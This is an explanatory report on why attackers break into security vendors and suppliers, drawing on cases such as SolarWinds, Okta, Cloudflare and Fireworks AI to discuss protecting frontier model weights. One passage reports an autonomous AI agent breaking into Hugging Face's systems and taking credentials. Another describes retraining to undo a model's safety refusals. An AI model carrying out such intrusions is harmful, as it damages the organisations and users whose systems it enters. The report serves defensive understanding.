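# Why security infrastructure is attacked, and what that means for protecting frontier AI model weights

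## Model weights, security infrastructure and the attackers they face

Security infrastructure is the products, services and teams that protect other systems. A company of any size buys much of it from specialists, such as a service that checks who is logging in, a program that watches laptops for malicious software, or a scanner that looks for known flaws in code. Attackers regularly break into these specialists' own systems, despite their expertise. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, collected several cases in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which makes antivirus software. The breach at LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. American intelligence agencies, whose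 staff break into foreign networks, have also lost secrets.

Break-ins at security firms are puzzling, since these firms should know the most about preventing them. They also matter a good deal to developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A thief can copy a model's weights in full, and the developers depend on much the same login services, scanners and laptop software as everyone else. An AI company cannot assume that it will keep out intruders who got into a security firm, and a break-in at one of its suppliers may lead to a break-in of its own.

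### What model weights are, and why a copy is enough

The kind of AI model that runs a chatbot is stored mostly as a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and the final numbers are the model weights. To answer a user's question, a server combines the words of the question with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, producing the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Using a finished model this way is called inference.

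Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. More recently, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who copies the weights avoids that spending, along with the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which is how the weights fit together. The architecture is hard to keep secret because its description is short and many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

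A copy of the weights also frees its holder from most of the model's safeguards. Filters that block dangerous questions or answers, account monitoring and user bans all run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a model running on somebody else's machines. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo that. Bengio and colleagues described how malicious users can retrain open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to download, to do harmful work or to reverse their safety training. Stolen weights would carry similar risks, and the thief would have none of a legitimate developer's legal or commercial reasons for caution.

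Removing harmful material from the training data is a safeguard that survives theft better, because it leaves less for a thief to unlock. Bengio and colleagues reported that it can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. In any case, nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. A website can take down the files it hosts but not the copies people have already saved, and the developer cannot push a correction to those copies.

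Copies of a model's weights sit in many places. During training, a cluster of thousands of chips holds the weights in memory and regularly saves snapshots to storage. Researchers load finished models to study and adapt them. Inference servers also need the weights, some to serve the company's own staff and many more to serve the public over the internet. Some customers run a model on their own premises, so a copy leaves the developer's buildings. RAND treated these as five separate environments that each need protection, and warned that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise sound system.

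### The tools that guard other systems

The products that make up security infrastructure differ mainly in what they check.

A login service verifies a person's identity and confirms it to other programs. An employee can sign in once, then open email, payroll and the company's code without entering another password. A password manager stores the passwords people still need for other sites, such as their bank's, and fills in the right one when they visit.

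Scanners check software or machines for known weaknesses. A typical scanner reads the list of outside components in a shopping app and warns the programmers that one is out of date and has a published flaw. Security agents, which are unrelated to AI agents, are small programs that run continuously on employees' machines. A familiar example is the antivirus program that stops someone from opening an infected attachment on an office laptop.

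A firewall controls which traffic can pass between networks, as a home router does when it blocks unexpected connections from the internet. A remote-access device sits at the edge of a company's network and lets authorized users connect from outside, so that an accountant working from home can open the same files as at the office.

### Credentials, suppliers and blast radius

Most of these tools rely on checking a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Engineers often call credentials "secrets". Software also logs in, through service accounts. For example, a program that copies a database to a backup server every night has its own account and key. It runs unattended, so no user is there to notice when a stranger uses that key.

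A recent breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, shows how an intruder can use stolen credentials to reach others. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). The intruder used them to access credentials that a small number of customers had stored with Fireworks for testing models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin. Fireworks has since cancelled and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts. Security teams call this rotation, and it is necessary because a stolen key works until somebody cancels it.

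A second intrusion came through a supplier. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on October 23 criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that access to reach the machines. Reaching a victim by tampering with a product or supplier it trusts is called a supply-chain attack. Fireworks was itself a supplier, and the harm spread to its customers. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to some stored records of its coding agents at work. David relayed Cursor's account that the records contained unredacted credentials, and that these led to a tampered extension in the marketplace from which Cursor's users install add-ons.

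The blast radius of a compromised account, machine or tool is everything an attacker can reach from it. Fireworks' blast radius included at least three well-known customers: Cursor, Uber and the workplace software company Notion. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off an alert. Notion lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, and most of the transcripts could not be tied to a person (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*).

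Tampering with a build pipeline can affect many people at once. A build pipeline (also called CI/CD) is the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. When a programmer changes a line in a phone app, the pipeline runs the tests, packages the new version and sends it to the app store, using credentials it holds. An intruder who controls the pipeline can publish tampered software under the company's name.

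Some attacks need no credential because they exploit a flaw in the software. Such a flaw is called a zero-day if attackers know about it before the software's maker has a fix. Heartbleed was a flaw in software that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. Attackers reportedly exploited it for months before its disclosure in 2014, and users could do little about it during that time. RAND noted that many systems remained open to attack long after a fix came out. Those later victims suffered a hygiene failure, a lapse in a known, routine precaution, as did LastPass with its two-year-old flaw.

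### Five levels of attacker and defence

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, because protection that stops an amateur hacker may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights. It also sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop operations of class OC3 or weaker.

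| Security level | Attacker class | What the system can probably stop | Who might be behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
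| SL4 | OC4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

In the third row, an insider is someone who misuses access the organisation gave them. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs, though the two have little in common, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

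The classes describe operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency might spend a week on one target and years on another, and only the second effort belongs in the last row. That row extends to operations far larger than those in the other rows, with about a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. RAND worded the top security level more cautiously than the rest, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

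The scale summarizes expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against them, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder them. The lower levels are probably best read as settled practice and the upper two as informed guesses.

Bengio and colleagues found that some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They added that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from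 stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and special hardware to keep weights from being copied ranked eighth. Some of the writers disclose a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the ranking came from the participants.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and public reporting up to early December 2026 includes no confirmed case at a frontier developer.

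The absence of confirmed thefts is decent evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and then released it or openly sold it, but much weaker evidence that no capable state has quietly stolen one. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing, and a state that had obtained the weights would be very unlikely to announce it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

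RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so nobody needed to break in.

The Fireworks breach comes closer to theft. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 described the incomplete models as unfinished model weights that the attackers had accessed. The models belonged to customers, and access does not by itself prove exfiltration, the copying of data out of an organisation without permission.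 Still, criminals reached customers' weights through stolen credentials and a supplier.

In other known intrusions at AI companies and their suppliers, attackers reached different kinds of data. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. OpenAI warned users that a breach at Mixpanel, an outside supplier, might have exposed their names, email addresses and approximate locations. Neither company reported a theft of weights.

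Attackers can also profit from a model without taking its weights, and news reports do not always distinguish these methods from weight theft. In "LLMjacking", criminals steal credentials for a paid AI service and resell the access while the victim gets the bill. Greig cited investigators at Google who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. In distillation, a company sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way since at least late 2024. A distiller can obtain much of what makes a model valuable, but it uses the same public interface as any paying customer, and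 the original weights stay on the developer's servers.

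## What makes a defensive system worth attacking

The intruders who broke into Fireworks, which does not sell security, went on to reach Cursor, Uber and Notion. A security vendor can be an even better target, because security products tend to have four properties that attackers want. Privilege is the ability to read or change nearly everything on the systems a product protects. Reach is the number of customers who depend on one vendor. Trust means that a customer's other defences readily let the product's traffic and updates through. Knowledge is the vendor's store of rules for detecting attacks, reports of unfixed flaws, and source code.

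Most security products have all four to some degree. The best-documented break-ins each turned mainly on one or two of them.

### Privilege: RSA and Lockheed Martin

An antivirus program has to open every file on a laptop to check it, and a login service can admit anyone to anything. Anyone who controls or can imitate such a product gets the same powers.

The American company RSA sold a login product called SecurID, a key fob that shows a new code about once a minute. An employee working from home types the code and a PIN to connect to the office network. Each fob contains a secret number, called its seed, and the employer's login server has a copy. The fob and the server both calculate the code from the seed and the time, so they agree without communicating. Anyone else with the seed can calculate the same code.

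In March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID. They had got in by emailing a few employees a spreadsheet that exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash. About 40 million fobs were in use at the time. RSA said that the stolen information would not by itself allow a successful attack on a customer, though it might help with a broader one. On May 21 the defence contractor Lockheed Martin detected intruders in its network, and on June 6 RSA confirmed that those intruders had used the information stolen in March. RSA offered to replace customers' fobs, and its parent company, EMC, put the cost of the breach at $66 million. Ten years later, former RSA staff told *Wired* that the thieves had copied the seeds.

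The seeds helped the attackers get past only one of Lockheed's defences. To log in as an employee, they also needed a username and a PIN, and had to know which fob belonged to whom. Lockheed said that it noticed the intrusion almost immediately and lost no customer, program or employee data. Still, an attacker who wants to enter a well-defended company may find it worthwhile to break in somewhere else first, even if that removes only one defence.

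More recent intruders have used the privileges of remote-access devices. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes a China-linked espionage group that exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within a three-month period in 2025. The group collected valid credentials from the devices' configuration files and used them to move deeper into the network. At one victim, it copied a backup of the system that manages the most powerful accounts, then extracted credentials from the backup outside the victim's network. Another group turned on the traffic-recording function in network equipment to capture passwords that other programs had sent unencrypted. Login services concentrate at least as much power, and attackers have broken into Microsoft and Okta, which sells a login service.

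### Reach and trust: SolarWinds and FireEye

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor the servers and network equipment of a large organisation. Orion monitors systems more than it defends them, but its position in a network is much like a security product's because it often holds administrator credentials for the machines it monitors, and customers routinely install its updates.

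Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent out updates to its Orion software that contained a back door, a hidden way in for an intruder. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the company's build pipeline and inserted the code before the pipeline signed the finished product. Computers check this signature to confirm that software comes from its maker, and the check passed because the updates did come from SolarWinds.

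One break-in let the hackers choose targets from thousands of networks. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed a tampered update, and in February 2021 the White House said the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Customers' trust in Orion also helped the back door stay hidden. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. SolarWinds had also advised customers to exempt Orion's folders from antivirus scans. This is common advice for business software because scans can interfere with a program's work, but when customers follow it, the scans miss any malware in the exempted folders.

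FireEye, a security firm best known for investigating other organisations' breaches, found the back door in Orion while investigating a breach of its own. On December 8, 2020, it announced that a state-backed intruder had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. The first clue was that somebody had registered a second phone to approve logins for a FireEye employee without the employee's knowledge. FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to Orion and published their findings on December 13. By then the first tampered updates were about nine months old, and government departments and large technology companies had been running them without noticing.

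By one broad measure, attacks through suppliers now make up a large share of breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred organisations, found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon counts cases like SolarWinds, where attackers tampered with a vendor's product, but also most cases where they only exploited a flaw in one. A company breached because it neglected to update its software can therefore count as a victim of a third-party breach, even if nobody attacked the vendor.

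### Knowledge: F5 and Trellix

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of products that stand in front of an organisation's websites and applications, spread visitors across its servers and can filter out attacks. On October 15, 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had gained long-term access to the systems its engineers use to develop BIG-IP. F5 had discovered the intrusion on August 9, and the US Justice Department had allowed it to delay the announcement. The intruder had copied parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. Some of the copied files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

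An attacker who steals a report of an unfixed flaw doesn't have to find one, but this advantage lasts only until the fix arrives. F5 released fixes for 44 flaws on the day of the announcement, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies a week to update the main products. F5 said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws and of no attacks that used the stolen information. Such a head start is valuable because attackers now exploit flaws so early. Mandiant reports that exploitation began on average 63 days after the fix came out in 2018, but an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

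Source code keeps its value for longer, since a thief can search it for flaws the vendor hasn't found. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) suspected this motive behind a series of intrusions at technology companies involving a back door called BRICKSTORM. The China-linked operators targeted clients' data and the companies' intellectual property, which may have included source code and development documents. They could use the code and documents to find new zero-days that work against every customer of the companies. Press reports linked the F5 intrusion to the same malware, though F5 did not name a country. Searching for flaws is also getting faster, and Google's analysts expected attackers to use AI in 2026 to find flaws and work out how to exploit them.

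Much less is known about a breach at Trellix, a security company formed from a 2021 merger of McAfee Enterprise and FireEye (Techzine, *Trellix reports data breach following unauthorized access to source code repository*). Trellix serves tens of thousands of organisations and says its products protect hundreds of millions of systems. At the start of May 2026, the company announced that someone had accessed part of its source code (Paganini, 2026, *Trellix discloses the breach of a code repository*). It had found no evidence that the intruder had exploited the code or interfered with the process that delivers updates to customers.

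Trellix did not say when the intrusion began, who was responsible or which products' code was exposed. Kovacs, in *Trellix Source Code Repository Breached*, suggested from the timing that the intrusion might be part of a campaign that had hit several other security companies, including Aqua Security, the maker of the Trivy scanner. Then a criminal group, RansomHouse, claimed responsibility and published screenshots that supposedly showed Trellix's internal systems, according to ThaiCERT's *RansomHouse Claims Breach of Trellix, Publishes Alleged Internal System Screenshots* (2026). Trellix said it was aware of the claim and was investigating, VPN Central reported. The two explanations may not be compatible, and there is little evidence for either. If Trellix's account is right and complete, the intruder gained knowledge but could not use Trellix to reach its customers, because they kept receiving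 genuine updates.

### Why attack a vendor when its customers are easier?

A security vendor is usually harder to break into than most of its customers, but an attacker who succeeds gains more. An attacker can compare the two targets by expected gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value of what success would bring.

A vendor can be a better target than any one of its customers, even if it is harder to break into, because one success can open the way to many of them. To use invented figures, suppose that breaking into any one customer is worth 1 to the attacker and that a direct attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The expected gain is 0.3. If the vendor has 1,000 such customers, an attack on it succeeds only 2% of the time, and a success opens the way to a tenth of the customers, the expected gain is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2, nearly seven times as much.

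| Attack | Chance of success | Customers reached | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, directly | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| The vendor | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| The vendor, at break-even | 0.3% | 100 | 0.3 |

The break-even rate is the direct attack's expected gain divided by the number of customers a successful vendor attack would reach: 0.3 ÷ 100 = 0.3%. On these numbers, a vendor that stops 99 out of 100 attacks is still the better target. It would have to stop 997 out of 1,000 to make attackers indifferent.

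The SolarWinds hack is a rough check on the assumption that an attacker reaches one customer in ten. About 109 of almost 18,000 customers are known victims, or 0.6%. That fraction is far smaller, presumably because the hackers had no use or no time for most of the others, but the number of victims is still close to the 100 in the example. At the same rate, a vendor with only 1,000 customers would have yielded about six victims, and the break-even chance would rise to 5%.

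The comparison leaves out the resources each attempt takes. If one attempt on the vendor takes as much work as seven attempts on customers, the attacker does slightly better with the customers, since seven direct attempts have an expected gain of 2.1. Groups with small budgets may be unable to attempt the vendor at all. States can attempt it, and an intelligence agency that runs many operations at once may accept a 98% chance of failure.

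It also leaves out detection. Customers who share a vendor can warn each other, so one customer's discovery may end the attack on all of them, as FireEye's did. If the vendor's customers lock the attacker out after ten break-ins, the expected gain falls to 0.2, below that of the direct attack. This gives an attacker a reason to break into only a few customers, and to do it quietly, even when thousands are exposed.

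The calculation changes most for an attacker who wants one particular victim. The chance of reaching a given customer through the vendor is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%, compared with 30% for attacking it directly. Going through the vendor makes sense only if the victim is very hard to breach by other means, or if the vendor's secrets are sure to give access to that victim. Lockheed Martin may have met both conditions reasonably well. A thief who wants the weights of one frontier model would face the same choice, and access to the security vendor's thousand other customers would be worth little to them.

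A payroll provider with 1,000 customers has the same reach as a security vendor with 1,000 customers. Security vendors differ in their privilege, trust and knowledge. Privilege makes each victim worth more because the intruder arrives with more power. Trust delays discovery, and knowledge makes the next attack easier.

### How often attackers exploit defensive products

Security writers often call defensive systems a prime target. This claim can be tested against three large yearly counts, from Google's analysts, Mandiant and Verizon, but they count different things.

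| Source | What it counts | Period | Result for security and network products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues | Zero-days that attackers exploited | 2025 | 21 of 90 |
| Mandiant | Break-ins that the firm investigated | 2025 | None of the three most exploited flaws |
| Verizon | Confirmed breaches from many contributors | November 2024 to October 2025 | Network devices in 5% of breaches where the target was known |

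Google's figure gives the strongest support. Security and networking products accounted for 23% of all the zero-days and about half of the 43 found in business technology. However, the category includes plain routers as well as firewalls, and it counts flaws, so a flaw that let attackers into a thousand companies counts the same as one they used once. Operating systems for computers and phones had 39 zero-days, nearly twice as many as security and networking products. Among manufacturers, the big technology companies ranked first, with security vendors directly behind them. SecurityWeek's report on Google's count lists 25 zero-days for Microsoft, 11 for Google and 8 for Apple.

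Different attackers also prefer different products. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation they attributed to state-sponsored espionage groups targeted security appliances and edge devices, which sit where a private network meets the internet. Companies that sell spyware to governments exploited more zero-days than those groups did and remained interested in phones and browsers. Google could attribute fewer than half of the year's zero-days to anyone, so these comparisons cover only a minority of cases.

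Mandiant's results count against the claim, at least for 2025. In 32% of the investigations where Mandiant could establish how attackers got in, they had exploited a flaw, which was the most common method. But the most exploited flaws were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which companies use for their finances, operations and documents. By contrast, the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in edge devices such as firewalls, routers and remote-access products, according to CyberScoop. A ranking of three or four flaws can change completely when one criminal group finds a good one, as happened with Oracle, so neither year's list is a reliable guide to the next.

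Such a ranking is based on cases from organisations that Mandiant investigated, which may not resemble other organisations. Google also owns Mandiant, and they share threat analysts, so the two counts are not fully independent.

Verizon has the broadest data, with more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Its "network" category includes routers and telephone and broadband equipment as well as firewalls and intrusion detectors. The share of breaches involving these devices rose from 1.5% to 5% in a year, level with laptops, phones and other user devices. Verizon had also moved remote-access products out of the "server" category because they sit at the edge of the network. The 2025 edition originally gave 0.3%, and the 1.5% appears to be the same year's figure recalculated under the new definition. If so, the change of definition doesn't explain the rise to 5%, which Verizon calls significant.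 Servers and people remained much more common targets.

The 2025 edition gave a higher figure that still circulates. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relayed that edge devices and virtual private networks (VPNs), a common kind of remote-access product, made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited a flaw, up from 3%. The 22% covers only those attacks, so it is compatible with the 5%, which is a share of all breaches with a known target.

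Together, the counts indicate that security and network products are a leading target for state-backed spies who have zero-days to use, and that attacks on these products have increased. But the products account for a small part of what goes wrong in the average breach.

### Are security firms' breaches only easier to see?

A good objection to all of this is that attackers may break into security firms no more often than into other companies, and the public may just hear about it more. Security firms employ people who are skilled at noticing intruders, and their customers and the press expect them to disclose breaches. FireEye, for example, noticed an intrusion that thousands of other Orion customers had missed. If it had been less competent, the public might never have learned that it was breached.

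The objection is strong against any argument from famous cases, including the four in this section. Answering it would require comparing the rate of break-ins at security firms with the rate at similar companies, including unreported break-ins. None of the three counts makes that comparison. The "high tech" sector made up the largest share of Mandiant's investigations, at 17%, but Mandiant gives no separate figure for security vendors. Verizon complains of a "culture of secrecy" around incidents in general.

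The objection is slightly weaker because disclosure is not always voluntary. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to report serious cyber incidents to investors, whatever their industry. F5, which is listed, gave a fairly detailed account, while the privately owned Trellix said very little even though it is a security firm. Extortion gangs also name victims in every industry.

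The counts are more reliable for attacks on security products, because most of the victims are not security firms. When attackers exploit a flaw in a firewall, they break into the bank or hospital that bought it, so the vendor's skill at detecting intruders has little effect on whether the attack is discovered. Discovery doesn't depend entirely on the victim either. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of organisations found the intrusion themselves, 34% heard about it from an outsider such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard from the attacker, typically in a ransom note.

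The counts for edge devices are probably too low because intrusions on them are hard to detect. Many of these devices cannot run security agents, and they keep few records for investigators to examine. Charrier and colleagues identified 14 zero-days in edge devices and warned that the true number was likely higher for this reason. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, which spies install on such devices, lasted an average of 393 days before discovery, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The median for all of the firm's cases was 14 days. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, since a few very long intrusions can raise an average, but the gap is very large.

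Attacks on browsers and phones may be undercounted too. Google's analysts think that browser zero-days have fallen recently partly because browsers are better protected and partly because attackers have learned to hide their activity. If many attacks on browsers and phones go undetected, the 23% share for security and networking products could be too high, even though the count for those products is too low.

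Another kind of evidence, the flaws a defender has had to address, doesn't depend on detecting attacks. Pat Opet, the head of security at JPMorganChase, told a conference in 2026 that half of the critical flaws the bank had addressed in the past year were in devices at the edge of its network. His remark was reported by Eclypsium, which sells protection for such devices, and it describes only one bank. It still suggests that these devices give attackers many flaws to exploit.

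## Ordinary lapses and why expert organisations make them

Attackers often get into expert organisations by logging in with a password, key or token that somebody should have protected better or cancelled, without exploiting a flaw in any product. People tend to blame such break-ins on poor hygiene. That term needs a strict definition, because almost any missing precaution can look like poor hygiene afterwards.

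A missing precaution is a hygiene failure if three things are true. Common practice or the organisation's own rules already called for the precaution. The organisation could have taken it with the staff and tools it had at the time. And the same attack would have failed if the precaution had been in place and nothing else had changed. The missed update at LastPass is a typical example.

Other common causes of break-ins don't fit this definition. RSA could not have patched the zero-day that let intruders in, because no patch existed. A design flaw is a weakness in the way a product is meant to work, so customers cannot remove it by updating the product or setting it up properly. An attacker can also trick an employee into opening a file or revealing a password. Training makes this less likely, but no routine precaution prevents it entirely.

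A single break-in can have several of these causes. Suppose an employee reads out a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department, and the password alone is enough to log in. The attacker succeeded through both deception and a hygiene failure, because also requiring a physical security key would have made the password useless on its own.

### The saved password at Okta

When a customer of Okta's login service reports a problem, Okta's support staff may ask for a recording of the traffic between the customer's browser and a website. These recordings can contain session tokens, the credentials a website gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies a token can pose as that user until the token expires.

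From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to files in Okta's support system belonging to 134 customers, and used session tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of the customers. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, traced the intrusion to a service account that could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. The intruder most likely obtained them by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

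Two of Okta's customers, both security companies, noticed something wrong before Okta did. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on September 29, and BeyondTrust on October 2. Okta first suspected that 1Password had a malware or phishing problem. Okta's investigators also searched the wrong records for two weeks. They looked for people opening files from within support cases, but the intruder had gone straight to a separate list of files, which the system logged as a different kind of event. On October 13 BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the intruder had used, which led Okta to the service account three days later.

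The saved password is probably a hygiene failure. Keeping work passwords out of personal accounts was a well-known precaution, and Okta could have enforced it with the browser setting it later used to block personal profiles on work laptops. It is unclear whether the intruder needed this lapse, because Okta never fully established how they got the password. The session tokens are closer to a design flaw, since they worked for anyone who had a copy, on any network. Okta responded by adding a product option that makes administrators log in again when their network changes.

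### Four credentials at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects other companies' websites, was one of the five customers. After the Okta intruder took a set of its credentials, Cloudflare set out to replace them all. It missed four out of thousands, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Staff had skipped one token and three service accounts because they mistakenly believed nobody used them.

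An attacker began trying the credentials on November 14, 2023. Two of them together gave access to Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of software bugs, and another led to the company's source code. The attacker read 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, including some on rotating credentials and on Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The attacker also packaged copies of 76 of the company's 11,904 code repositories, which hold each project's code and its history. Cloudflare could not tell whether those copies had left its network and assumed they had.

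On November 23 the attacker added one of the service accounts to a group of administrators. This set off an automatic alert, and Cloudflare's staff disabled the account 35 minutes later. They found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or the network that serves customers. But they could not be sure of this at first, so Cloudflare rotated all its production credentials, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems. It even returned equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil to the manufacturers for inspection, although the attacker had failed to get into the data centre. The work was Cloudflare's top priority for over a month.

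This case meets all three conditions easily. Cloudflare had already decided to rotate these credentials, it had rotated thousands of others, and the attacker got in with the ones it missed. Aqua Security, the maker of the Trivy scanner, also left a rotation incomplete in 2026.

### How likely is a perfect rotation?

Rotating thousands of credentials without missing any is much harder than rotating one. Suppose a company has 5,000 to replace and a 99.9% chance of rotating each one correctly. The expected number of misses is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, and the chance of missing none is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

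| Chance of handling each credential correctly | Expected misses | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.999% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even an error rate of one in 10,000 leaves a 39% chance of at least one miss. A thief who has stolen the whole set can try every credential in it, so one miss may be enough to let them in.

The last column assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that missing one credential doesn't make the company more likely to miss another. The expected number of misses doesn't depend on this assumption. Cloudflare's errors were not independent, because all four came from the same mistaken belief. Suppose the 5,000 credentials belong to 1,000 teams with five each, and each team has the same 99.9% chance of rotating all five, and otherwise rotates none. The company still misses five on average,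 but its chance of missing none rises from 0.7% to 37%. However, each team that forgets leaves the thief five working credentials.

Errors with a shared cause can also have a shared remedy, which here is to cancel any credential believed to be unused. If the belief is right, cancelling the credential does no harm. If it is wrong, some program stops working and its users soon complain, which is inconvenient but much better than discovering through a break-in that the credential still worked.

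### Two break-ins at Microsoft

Microsoft's login system gives users tokens that its email servers accept as proof of identity. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the servers check the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

In May 2023 a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to read email. The victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft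 Exchange Hack*).

The stolen key dated from 2016, but Microsoft's systems still accepted it in 2023 because the company had neglected to rotate it, according to the Board's findings as reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack on Exchange*. Microsoft had rotated these keys by hand, but the Board found that it stopped in 2021 after a rotation contributed to a major outage. The attackers also exploited a separate flaw that let a key meant for consumer accounts work on Microsoft's email service for organisations.

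How the group got the key is still unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in a crash report, a file saved when a program fails. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had never found a crash report containing the key. Nobody can therefore say whether the theft itself involved a hygiene failure. The missed rotation was a hygiene failure, because retiring old keys was standard practice and would have made the stolen key useless. The flaw in the email service was a zero-day.

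The other break-in began in late November 2023. Microsoft (2024) blamed Midnight Blizzard, its name for the Russian intelligence hackers who had also tampered with SolarWinds' updates. They tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. They guessed the password of an old test account, which had no second login factor, such as a code from a phone.

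The test account gave the hackers access to an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems, though a test account should not lead to anything important. The hackers used that application to get access to mailboxes. They copied emails from senior leaders and from security and legal staff, looking at first for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024.

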